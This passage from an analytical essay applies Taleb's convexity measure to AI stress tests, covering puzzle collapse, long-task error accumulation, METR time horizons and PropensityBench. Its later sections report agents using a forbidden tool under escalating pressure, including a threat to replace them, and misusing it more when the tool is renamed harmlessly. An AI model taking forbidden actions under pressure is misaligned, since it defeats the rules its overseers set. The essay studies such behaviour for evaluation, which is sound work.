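| Corrupted input | Share of characters replaced | Whether anyone could still answer the question |
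| Distractors | Number of irrelevant sentences | Length of the input |
| Input length | Number of pages | Position of the relevant passage |
| Task length | Number of steps | Difficulty of each step |
| Pressure | Minutes until a deadline | Whether the task is still possible in the time |

The value of H depends on how the stressor is measured, which is a problem when the stressor is pressure. Suppose an evaluator writes mild, firm and threatening versions of a request to break a rule, and an agent complies in 2, 6 and 20 percent of runs. If the versions are evenly spaced, H is +5 percentage points, which indicates fragility because a high rate of misbehaviour is bad. But if the step from firm to threatening is 3.5 times as big as the step from mild to firm, the response is a straight line and does not indicate fragility. Nobody has a unit of threat that could settle how far apart the versions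 are, though a deadline can at least be varied in equal steps of minutes.

An AI developer could take the central dose and Δ from records of how people use the model. If users' documents average 20 pages with a mean deviation of 10, natural choices are 20 pages for the central dose and 10 for Δ. Taleb and Douady recommend checking that the result holds for larger and larger steps, to rule out what they call "pseudo-convexities". Five evenly spaced doses are enough to calculate H at each of the three middle doses, and again at the third dose with a double step.

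AI evaluators have a big advantage over bank regulators because they can put the real system under stress. An evaluator who wants to know how an AI model handles 40-page documents can give it some. The evaluator can also push the model until it fails, then start again with an identical copy.

The stressor used in the laboratory may still differ from the one in real use, and the grading can be wrong. If a second AI model grades the answers and its grading gets stricter as the inputs get messier, its errors will change the shape of the curve, just as a bad bank model would.

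### Why a failing agent can look antifragile

Suppose an agent completes each step of a task correctly 99 percent of the time and one mistake ruins the whole task. It will finish a 50-step task with probability 0.605, a 100-step task with probability 0.366 and a 150-step task with probability 0.221. At 100 steps,

H = (0.605 + 0.221) / 2 − 0.366 = +0.047

A higher success rate is better, so someone who looked only at the sign would call this agent antifragile, although it fails almost two thirds of the time.

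The calculation is correct, but it doesn't mean that the agent copes well with long tasks. If half the tasks had 50 steps and half had 150, the agent would finish 41.3 percent of them, which is more than if they all had 100. Shortening a task from 100 steps to 50 raises the agent's chance of finishing by more than lengthening it to 150 lowers it, because the agent was already likely to fail at 100.

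The same thing happens with any constant error rate. If the agent succeeds at each step with probability q, it finishes a task of n steps with probability qⁿ, and

H = qᵃ × [(q^Δ + q^−Δ) / 2 − 1]

The part in square brackets is positive for any q between 0 and 1 and any step size. H is therefore positive for both good and terrible agents, and Taleb and Douady's check with larger steps won't reveal the problem.

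The result is worse if the agent becomes more error-prone as it works. A second hypothetical agent has a 0.02 percent chance of an error at the first step, and that chance rises by 0.02 percentage points with each step, reaching 1 percent at step 50, 2 percent at step 100 and 3 percent at step 150.

| | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps | H at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.605 | 0.366 | 0.221 | +0.047 |
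| Deteriorating agent | 0.774 | 0.362 | 0.101 | +0.076 |

The deteriorating agent is the brittle one but has the higher H. Shorter tasks would have made a better test. With a central dose of 50 steps and a Δ of 25, H is +0.019 for the steady agent and −0.024 for the deteriorating one.

The deteriorating agent's H changes sign because its response curve is S-shaped. It starts near 100 percent, falls steeply and then levels off near zero. So does the accuracy of this invented model, which answers questions containing more and more typing errors:

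| Characters replaced | Accuracy | H (Δ = 5 percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.3% | |
| 10% | 88.1% | −3.9 |
| 15% | 73.1% | −4.1 |
| 20% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 26.9% | +4.1 |
| 30% | 11.9% | +3.9 |
| 35% | 4.7% | |

H is negative above the midpoint of the curve and positive below it. It is zero at the midpoint, where the model loses accuracy fastest. Taleb and West describe the same change of sign for drugs.

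Taleb and Douady classify S-shaped responses as "robust" because an outcome with a floor can't have a long tail of ever-worse results. The score has such a floor, but the harm may not. For example, a benchmark may give zero both to an agent that leaves a form unfinished and to one that deletes the customer's records. An evaluator who cares about rare disasters, as Taleb does, would need to measure an outcome that distinguishes the two, such as the cost of repairing the damage.

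### The choice of scale

H depends on the scale used to express a model's performance. Accuracy is one option, but statisticians often convert a probability p to log odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], which have no upper or lower limit. In the typing-error example, each extra 5 percent of corrupted characters lowers the log odds by exactly 1, so the curve becomes a straight line and H is zero at every dose. The fragility at low doses and the apparent antifragility at high doses both disappear, even though the model's answers are the same.

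Log odds don't help with the two agents, though. What separates them is the plain logarithm of the probability of success:

| H at 100 steps, calculated from | Steady agent | Deteriorating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | +0.047 | +0.076 |
| Log odds of success | +0.134 | +0.094 |
| Logarithm of the probability of success | 0 | −0.255 |

The probability of completing a task is the product of the probabilities of success at each step, so its logarithm is a sum. If every step carries the same risk, the logarithm falls in a straight line as the number of steps grows, and if later steps are riskier, it bends downward. Evaluators could also plot the error rate per step.

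Taleb and West make a similar recommendation for cancer research. Researchers often report the fraction of tumour cells that survive a treatment. Taleb and West complain that this "obscures convexity", because survival depends exponentially on how fast the cells grow or die. They prefer to plot the growth rate against the dose. The same advice seems to apply to an agent's chance of reaching the end of a task, which is also a kind of survival.

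H also depends on whether the evaluator varies the dose by equal amounts or by equal ratios. For the steady agent, with a central dose of 50 steps, H is +0.019 if the other two tasks have 25 and 75 steps, but −0.033 if the evaluator halves and doubles the length to get 25 and 100. Halving and doubling is reasonable when task lengths vary enormously, but here it would lead the evaluator to the opposite conclusion about the same agent.

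The right scale depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how many tasks an agent will finish should use the probability of success, and a developer who wants to know whether the agent deteriorates should use the logarithm of that probability or the error rate per step. Evaluators should choose the scale before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that gives the verdict they want.

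AI researchers have argued about a closely related problem since 2023, when *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) questioned whether language models suddenly acquire new abilities as they get bigger. The paper pointed out that many tests give credit only if every token (a word, part of a word or digit) in the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens right with a probability of about p^L, so a smooth improvement in p can look like a sudden jump in accuracy.

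Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The ability to produce four- and five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly in larger models when the researchers counted only perfect answers, but performance improved smoothly with model size when they counted the wrong tokens. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed jumps appeared under two measures that mark an answer either right or wrong. The researchers also found that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, which is the pattern of the steady agent.

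Later work suggests that the choice of measure doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of models at different stages of training on two sets of exam questions. When the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave the correct answer, performance still began to rise sharply at a certain point. The same happened with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities.

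*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models' results on an addition task fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time. By contrast, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a reanalysis of thousands of models on 12 benchmarks, none of which showed the classic sharp transition.

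These studies mostly compare models of different sizes or at different stages of training and don't put one finished model under increasing stress, but the same caution applies. A bend that appears on several reasonable measures is more likely to reflect the model's behavior than one that appears only in the percentage of perfect answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends varying the prompts and separating the questions by difficulty, because a mixture of easy and hard questions can create a threshold that neither group has.

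### How many questions the test needs

A bank's stress-test model normally gives the same answer every time, but an AI model's score depends on which questions the evaluator happened to choose and often on randomness in the model's answers. If the evaluator uses n different questions at each dose, and the accuracies at the smaller, central and larger doses are p₋, p₀ and p₊, the standard error of H is

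SE = √{[p₋(1 − p₋) + p₊(1 − p₊)] / 4n + p₀(1 − p₀) / n}

With 500 questions per dose and accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error of H is about 0.027, which gives a 95 percent margin of error of a little over five percentage points. Model B's H of −7.5 points would be clearly distinguishable from zero, but the steady agent's +4.7 points would not, because its margin of error would be about 5.1 points.

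Halving the step size Δ cuts H to about a quarter but leaves the standard error almost unchanged, so the evaluator needs roughly 16 times as many questions to detect the same curvature. Larger steps make curvature easier to measure but are more likely to reach the floor or ceiling.

Using the same questions at every dose makes the estimate of H more precise without adding questions. Suppose a model answers 60, 50 and 40 percent correctly at three doses, and never recovers a question it got wrong at a lower dose. Then 80 percent of the questions have the same result at all three doses and contribute nothing to H. The questions it loses in the first step add half a point each, and those it loses in the second subtract half a point each. With 500 questions, the standard error is 0.010, compared with 0.027 for a separate set of 500 at each dose. Matching that precision with separate sets would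 take more than seven times as many questions per dose.

A real model may get a question wrong at a low dose and right at a higher one, and the more often this happens by chance, the less the evaluator gains. Asking each question several times reduces this noise but can't make up for having too few questions.

Using the same questions at every length also keeps the longer documents from having harder questions, and it shows the evaluator where the model starts to fail each one. For example, a model might answer each of 100 questions correctly up to a certain document length and never beyond it. If these breaking points are spread evenly between 11 and 110 pages, overall accuracy falls by one point per page, so H is zero at every dose in that range even though the model fails each question abruptly. A customer who asks only one kind of question might see the model go from answering every question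 correctly to answering none within a few pages of added length.

### A "Jensen gap" that doesn't measure performance

A few researchers have cited Taleb's work when testing AI systems, but their measures differ from H in important ways. The most ambitious attempt is the Cognitive Antifragility Framework for Evaluation (CAFE), from the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez, 2026) introduced the method.

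The researchers wrote 50 requests to assess the risks of an imaginary bank and made ten harder versions of each, giving 500 stressed prompts. The harder versions combined four stressors at randomly chosen strengths: contradictory claims, extra detail, ambiguous references and out-of-date figures. In one version, an internal note described the bank's capital as both comfortably above its target and below the level that should trigger a recovery plan.

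Five systems built from language models answered the prompts. One used a single agent, and the other four combined several agents, using specialists, a debate, a controller that could prompt for a stricter answer, or an ensemble of independent analysts. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 on four qualities, including coherence and how well it resolved contradictions.

| System | Average quality, original prompts | Average quality, stressed prompts | Fall in quality | "Jensen gap" |
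|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.831 | 0.566 | 31.8% | +0.079 |
| Specialists | 0.814 | 0.547 | 32.8% | +0.087 |
| Debate | 0.834 | 0.553 | 33.7% | +0.078 |
| Controller | 0.821 | 0.553 | 32.6% | +0.081 |
| Ensemble | 0.840 | 0.543 | 35.4% | +0.098 |

All five systems got much worse, yet all had a positive gap, which de la Chica and colleagues call "antifragility-compatible". The ensemble had the largest gap and also lost the most quality.

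This is possible because the gap is calculated from the strengths of the stressors, not from quality. De la Chica and colleagues first fitted curves that predict the judge's four scores from the strengths of the four stressors. They then worked backwards from each answer's scores to estimate the strengths that would best explain them. The gap is the difference between the variance of these estimated strengths and the variance of the original ones, added up over the four stressors.

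H and the CAFE gap both use Jensen's inequality, but H applies it to the response curve, to test whether performance falls faster as stress increases. The CAFE gap applies it to the square of the stress, so a positive gap means only that the reconstructed stress is more spread out than the stress in the prompts. A system could have a positive gap whether its performance fell at a steady, accelerating or slowing rate.

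Some of the extra spread may be noise. An unrelated error in an estimate adds its own variance to the variance of the true values. On average, the fitted curves explained less than half of the variation in the judge's scores, so the reconstruction could contain a lot of error. De la Chica and colleagues resampled their data to show that the gaps were reliably above zero, but noise that always widens the spread would produce the same result. They could check by simulating a system that responds linearly to stress, with the same amount of noise, and seeing whether its gap was also positive.

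They do not claim that any of the systems benefits from stress. They describe the gap as a sign that stress produces variation that some future system might learn from, and they acknowledge that the study covers only one subject and relies on an automatic judge. The judge could have exaggerated the fall in quality because it took marks off for ignoring contradictions and outdated figures, and the original prompts presumably offered fewer chances to make those mistakes.

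The study came close to measuring H. The fitted curves include a squared term for each stressor, with a coefficient α. When the other stressors are held at the middle of their range, H for that stressor at its own midpoint is exactly αΔ². The paper's tables show how well the curves fit but not these coefficients. Anyone with the data could estimate α and find out whether, say, each further contradiction did more damage than the last, as far as the curves can be trusted.

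### Other meanings of "antifragile"

In an earlier study, *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning* (2023), Pravin, Martino and colleagues applied stress inside neural networks by setting more and more parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) to zero. They tested four kinds of image classifier, all much smaller than today's language models, and measured accuracy at each stage on both ordinary images and images altered to mislead the network.

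Pravin and colleagues ran a scaled test in which they removed increasing shares of a network's parameters. They compared the network's performance with a baseline that falls in proportion to the share removed. If the network stays above the baseline on average, they call the parameters antifragile.

That can contradict H. Suppose a network keeps 90 percent of its original accuracy after losing half its parameters, and almost none after losing all of them. Its 90 percent is far above the 50 percent baseline, so the network counts as antifragile. But if the central dose and the step are both half the parameters, H is about (100 + 0) / 2 − 90 = −40 points. The network loses little accuracy at first and then almost all the rest, which is what Taleb means by fragile.

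The scores were still useful, which is a reason to take the method seriously whatever one calls the parameters. When Pravin and colleagues retrained only the layers they had classed as robust or antifragile, the networks performed better on the misleading images than after ordinary training.

Jin and Lee, whose position paper criticised static benchmarks, define "antifragile" over a series of updates, so a single model can't be antifragile in their sense. They take the gap between the best possible way of acting in the real world and the way that looks best to developers, given their imperfect understanding, and average it over successive updates. They call the system antifragile if this average falls over time and fragile if it rises.

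This definition can easily give a different result from Taleb's. If three successive versions of a model have gaps of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the running average falls from 0.4 to 0.35 to 0.3, and Jin and Lee would call the system antifragile. Each version's performance might still collapse on 40-page documents. The average can also keep falling when the latest version is worse than the one before it. With gaps of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.25, it falls from 0.4 to 0.3 to about 0.28.

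Jin and Lee's measure is also much harder to calculate than H, because nobody knows the best possible way for an AI system to act in the real world. They suggest using detailed simulations, or comparing the system with the best model developers can currently build. Simulations would bring back the problem bank regulators have with their models.

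## What have scaled tests of AI models found that benchmark scores did not show?

Since 2025, several research groups have published response curves for AI models, mostly without using Taleb's terms. Some made a task larger or longer and measured accuracy. Others put an agent under growing pressure to break a rule and counted how often it did.

A bad result in a scaled test doesn't always show that scaling the stressor was worthwhile. If a model already fails at the lowest dose, the new task has exposed a weakness that a fixed suite including that task would also have found. If the model fails only at a high dose, one harder benchmark would have been enough. Measuring curvature is useful when the changes between doses provide information that no single result does, such as evidence of a collapse just beyond the hardest question.

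### Puzzles that get bigger

The best-known of these experiments is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size can be varied. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

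"The Illusion of Thinking" used puzzles because ordinary benchmark scores could not show why reasoning helped models more on some tests than on others. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, models did about as well without reasoning as with it when both versions could write the same amount of text. Reasoning helped more on the 2024 exams of AIME, an American maths competition, and more still on the 2025 exams. Reasoning might help more with harder problems, or fewer of the newer questions might have leaked into the training data. Human competitors found the 2025 exams easier, which suggests leaks, though the scores alone could not confirm this.

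The puzzle results were clearer. On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning models pulled ahead on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles but collapsed at nine.

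Critics soon argued that the collapse was an artefact of the test. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, notes that a model has to write out every move, at about ten tokens each, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well below that size, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. But some models had written that they would stop early to keep the answer short, which might explain the failures. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution, several models succeeded with 15 disks, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

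Writing a program shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry it out without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues had found that giving the models the method in the prompt hardly helped. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so answer length cannot be the whole explanation.

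A second, more damaging objection concerned the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without anyone being left with the wrong company. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the first version of the Apple paper marked models wrong for not solving it. That part of the response curve therefore contained no information about the models. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these cases, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They add that most models already collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

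When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across the river in a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat that held three, because those puzzles have very few valid solutions. An evaluator who calculated H using the number of pairs as the dose would therefore wrongly assume that more pairs means more stress.

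The number of disks is a better measure, but it can create a cliff on its own. Suppose an invented model gets every move right with a probability of 99.5 percent, whatever the size of the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

The model is exactly as reliable at move 500 as at move five, although its results appear to collapse between six and nine disks. Its results match those of the steady agent in the earlier example when they are plotted against the number of moves instead of disks.

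The real models probably did make more mistakes per move as the puzzles grew, though. In eight-disk puzzles, the first mistake typically came around move 40. If mistakes were that common at every size, a model would finish a five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. The rise in its error rate seems to have been uneven. It made more than 100 correct moves in a ten-disk puzzle and went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks.

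Most of what the puzzles showed about accuracy came from making them harder. A fixed benchmark of ten-disk puzzles would also have shown the failure, though not where it began. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point where accuracy collapsed they began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Testing a single size would have missed this drop in effort because it would have given only one token count. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar drop when they asked for a few moves at a time.

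### Newer models on the same kind of puzzle

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), using nine puzzles, each with at least five levels of difficulty, and six models, most of them newer. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded, while the other four models collapsed. On a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, every model was perfect through the third level, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth, and none passed the fifth.

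GPT-5 Pro collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi, as did other models, but it was perfect up to level six on Boolean satisfiability, a puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Most of the other models began to fail that puzzle at level three. Newer models have moved some of the collapse points, but not in every puzzle. The tested models are no longer the leading ones, so these limits may have moved again.

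Utsho and colleagues sensibly define the point of collapse as the dose at which accuracy falls fastest. As with the typing-error model, H may be close to zero at that dose, so an evaluator looking for it should compare accuracy at neighbouring doses instead. The levels are also ranked by difficulty but not equally spaced, so H would mean little here.

### Tasks with more steps

A long puzzle requires both planning and careful execution. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the planning. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each common five-letter word. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The stressor they scaled was the number of turns.

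All but the two smallest of the open models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69. The models' accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, so they resembled the deteriorating agent rather than the steady one.

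Sinha and colleagues then tested two possible causes of the decline, the growing length of the input and the buildup of the model's own mistakes in it. They separated the two by rewriting the model's earlier answers. When they made all of those answers correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Very large models, with more than 200 billion parameters, stayed almost perfect. But as the researchers put in more wrong answers, even the very large models did steadily worse, so errors in a model's earlier answers made further errors more likely.

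A benchmark of single additions would not have shown this result, because nearly all these models would have scored full marks. Explaining the effect of the first stressor also required varying a second, the share of wrong answers in the conversation. Newer models seem to avoid this collapse. The reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all of them were right.

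For the leading models of 2025, the researchers put all the words into a single turn and looked for the largest number a model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. If a model's error rate per step is constant, like the steady agent's, its accuracy on one step follows from that number:

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy on one step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
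| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

On a benchmark of 1,000 separate steps, GPT-5 would make a mistake about once in every ten runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 about once in every two. Both would usually score 100 percent, yet GPT-5 can handle tasks five times as long. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the length of task a model can complete as an unbounded measure derived from a bounded one, the error rate. Length is therefore useful for comparing models whose scores are bunched near the ceiling. But the models are easier to tell apart because the tasks are longer, and a single fixed test with a 1,000-step task would also have separated GPT-5 from the others.

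Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial. A real agent can often notice a mistake and correct it, and different actions carry different risks. But the researchers also found that earlier errors led to more errors in three more realistic benchmarks for agents.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of realistic tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) sets out the formula, which can be written as

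P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The steepness, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon has grown quickly. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the longest horizon on METR's current set of tasks doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting only from 2023. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task length from the models' own results instead of timing people. It puts the horizon of the leading 2025 models at between one and two and a half hours and estimates that the horizon doubles about every six months.

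METR's tasks are now too short for the strongest models. The longest take about 30 hours, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that METR fits the trend only to models with horizons of 16 hours or less. A scaled test can saturate like a fixed benchmark if its makers cannot increase the stressor any further.

Any H calculated from these published curves is largely determined by their formula. For tasks half as long and twice as long as a model's horizon, the two chances of success add up to exactly 1 whatever the values of h and β. Their average is therefore 50 percent and H is zero, for a very brittle model as well as a very gradual one. To look for curvature, an evaluator would need the model's results on the individual tasks.

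The steepness is more useful. Imagine two models that both have a horizon of two hours. One succeeds 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks, while the other reaches 80 percent only on tasks of 12 minutes. By the formula, their chances on longer tasks are:

| Length of task | Steep model | Gradual model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 30% |

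A customer with one-hour tasks should prefer the steep model, and a customer with eight-hour tasks should prefer the gradual one. The 50 percent horizon alone does not show this difference, but anyone who also knows the 80 percent horizon can calculate β.

The dose is open to question here too, because a task that takes a person longer is not necessarily harder for an AI model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-estimates the horizons with a different conversion from human time to difficulty, and its results differ from METR's mainly for horizons between two and 30 minutes. According to the paper, the relationship between human time and difficulty could also change for tasks longer than a day, and the usual checks would not detect this. If two-day tasks were hardly any harder for AI models than one-day tasks, a slightly better model could appear to have a far longer horizon.

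### An agent under pressure to break a rule

Pressure can also affect how a model behaves. In the largest scaled test of this, *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) wrote 979 scenarios in which an agent has a task in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or "self-proliferation", which includes copying itself and acquiring resources. They ran each scenario under six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, financial losses or a threat to replace the agent, for a total of 5,874 tests per model.

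The agent has a safe tool and a forbidden tool that could each finish the job, and its instructions explain what harm the forbidden one would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, not in anything it did. It can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool, which works. All the tools are simulated, so no one is harmed.

Each run starts without pressure, and the agent has up to 12 turns. If it has not used the forbidden tool by the end of them, it receives a message that raises the pressure slightly and gets up to 12 more turns. This repeats through 12 levels. Under time pressure, for instance, the deadline shrinks from more than six months away to less than an hour. The messages also start as automated notifications and later come from executives and board members. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool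 or completes the last level.

On average, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9 percent by the end. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest final rate, rising from 2.2 to 10.5 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, rising from 37.1 to 79.0 percent. When the researchers asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models answered "no" more than 99 percent of the time, so ignorance of the rules does not explain their use of it.

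A model's rating on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard would not have predicted its misuse rate. The correlation between the two was only about 0.10, so the models that users preferred were not noticeably safer.

Some of the findings did not depend on the amount of pressure. In a second set of runs, Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name. In one scenario, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool did the same thing, and the instructions still forbade it and described the harm, but average misuse rose to 64.2 percent. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. The pressure was the same in both sets of runs, so testers could have found this with a fixed suite that included both names.

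The new test also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro misused the tool in 37.1 percent of scenarios without any pressure, a result that did not depend on scaling the stressor. Gemini 2.0 Flash better shows the value of scaling. Without pressure, it misused the tool in 3.7 percent of scenarios, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4's 3.6 percent. By the last level, Gemini 2.0 Flash had reached 77.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 only 12.2 percent. This is a real example of the pattern illustrated by the two invented models that had the same score on 20-page documents.

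### Where on the curve the misuse appears

The paper reports what share of each model's misuse had occurred by each level. Multiplying these shares by the final rates gives approximate response curves. For the models below, the curves match the separately reported rates at zero pressure to within one point. The first seven columns of figures are percentages of scenarios. The last two columns give H in percentage points, the first of them around level 1 with a step of one level and the second around level 10 with a step of two levels.

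| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | H at 1 | H at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 79.0 | −5.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 30.9 | 51.1 | 70.8 | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.8 | −3.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 21.5 | 36.1 | 40.8 | 46.1 | −4.3 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 12.1 | 12.2 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
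| o3 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | −1.2 | −0.1 |

For a misuse rate, a positive H would indicate fragility. At level 1, H is negative for all five models because so much of the misuse occurs straight away. On average across all 12 models, 58 percent of the misuse, including misuse at level 0, had occurred by the first pressure message. An evaluator who started with a severe scenario, as bank regulators do, would find an H of almost exactly zero at level 10 and would not learn how quickly misuse had risen.

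The largest jump for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 27 points, is between no pressure (level 0) and the mildest pressure. H cannot be centred on level 0 because there is no lower level to compare it with. The simple difference between the first two levels is a much better warning than H.

GPT-4o is an exception because its misuse speeds up in the middle of the scale. Its H is +1.3 points with a central dose of level 4 and a step of two levels. This could be real fragility, but it might also come from the messages. Seven of the 12 models had more new misuse at level 4 than at level 3, which suggests that the fourth message is a bigger step up than the third. The levels are ordered by severity, but nobody knows whether they are evenly spaced.

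### More pressure, or more chances?

A deeper problem with the design is that the curve cannot go down, even if an agent would behave better under severe pressure than under mild pressure. A run ends at the first misuse, and the score at each level counts all the misuse up to that point. Each level also gives the agent up to 12 more turns in which misuse could occur.

A hypothetical agent that ignored pressure and had a 5 percent chance of using the forbidden tool at every level would have a cumulative score of 5 percent at level 0, 30 percent by level 6 and 49 percent by level 12. The last figure is slightly higher than the real models' average of 46.9 percent. With a central dose of level 6 and a step of six, H would be about −3 points, even though the agent does not respond to pressure.

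One can partly correct for this by calculating, at each level, the share of runs still going that ended in misuse there. For GPT-4o, that share was 4 percent at level 0, 11 percent after the first message, 2 percent at levels 2 and 3, and between about 3 and 6 percent from level 4 onwards. The first message clearly had an effect, but GPT-4o's climb from 16 to 46 percent looks much like the result of giving an agent ten more chances at a roughly constant risk.

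For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 34 percent at level 1 to 10 percent at level 4 and around 2 percent at level 6. The scenarios in which the model gave in most easily had dropped out by the later levels, leaving only those where it was most resistant, so the decline does not show that strong pressure made it safer. The same selection could be hiding a growing effect of pressure on GPT-4o.

The agent also remembers the earlier levels. By level 8 it may have seen dozens of errors from the safe tool and seven earlier messages, so its behaviour there is not a response to level 8 alone. Even at level 0 it is under some strain, because it has a job that it cannot finish within the rules. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, call this situation "agentic pressure" and found that agents in it gave up safety to get the job done. More advanced reasoning made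 this worse, because the models used it to justify what they did. The PropensityBench results are more mixed on that point, since the best model, o3, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reason before they answer.

*Pressure Reveals Character*, another 2026 benchmark, also escalates pressure over several turns of a conversation. It tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions and simulated tools. Even the best models had gaps in particular categories, and most had weaknesses throughout. The suite is more realistic but still fixed. It does not apply pressure in graded doses from which curvature could be calculated, so it can show that a model gives in but not how much additional pressure that took.

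Starting a new conversation at each pressure level would settle much of the uncertainty about PropensityBench. Each run would have no history and the same limit of 12 turns, so thirteen runs would take at most 156 turns per scenario, the same maximum as one existing run. The misuse rate could then fall as well as rise from one level to the next, and H would describe the effect of the pressure if the levels were evenly spaced. A second set of runs could keep the history but replace each new message with a neutral reminder. If GPT-4o's misuse rate still reached about 40 percent, repetition would explain most of its result.

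The original design would still be worth keeping alongside these. Real deadlines get closer while an agent's attempts keep failing, and a company may mainly want to know how often its agent will have broken the rules by the end of a bad day. The cumulative score is the right measure for that, as long as nobody reads it as the effect of pressure alone.

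## Can one stressor stand for many?

Most scaled tests turn up one stressor and hold everything else still. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it can hide most of the fragility when several things go wrong at once. The bank figures from Taleb and colleagues show by how much. They exposed their model of Bank 1 to faster credit growth, higher credit losses and lower income, first separately and then together. With steps of one mean deviation, its capital ratio changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

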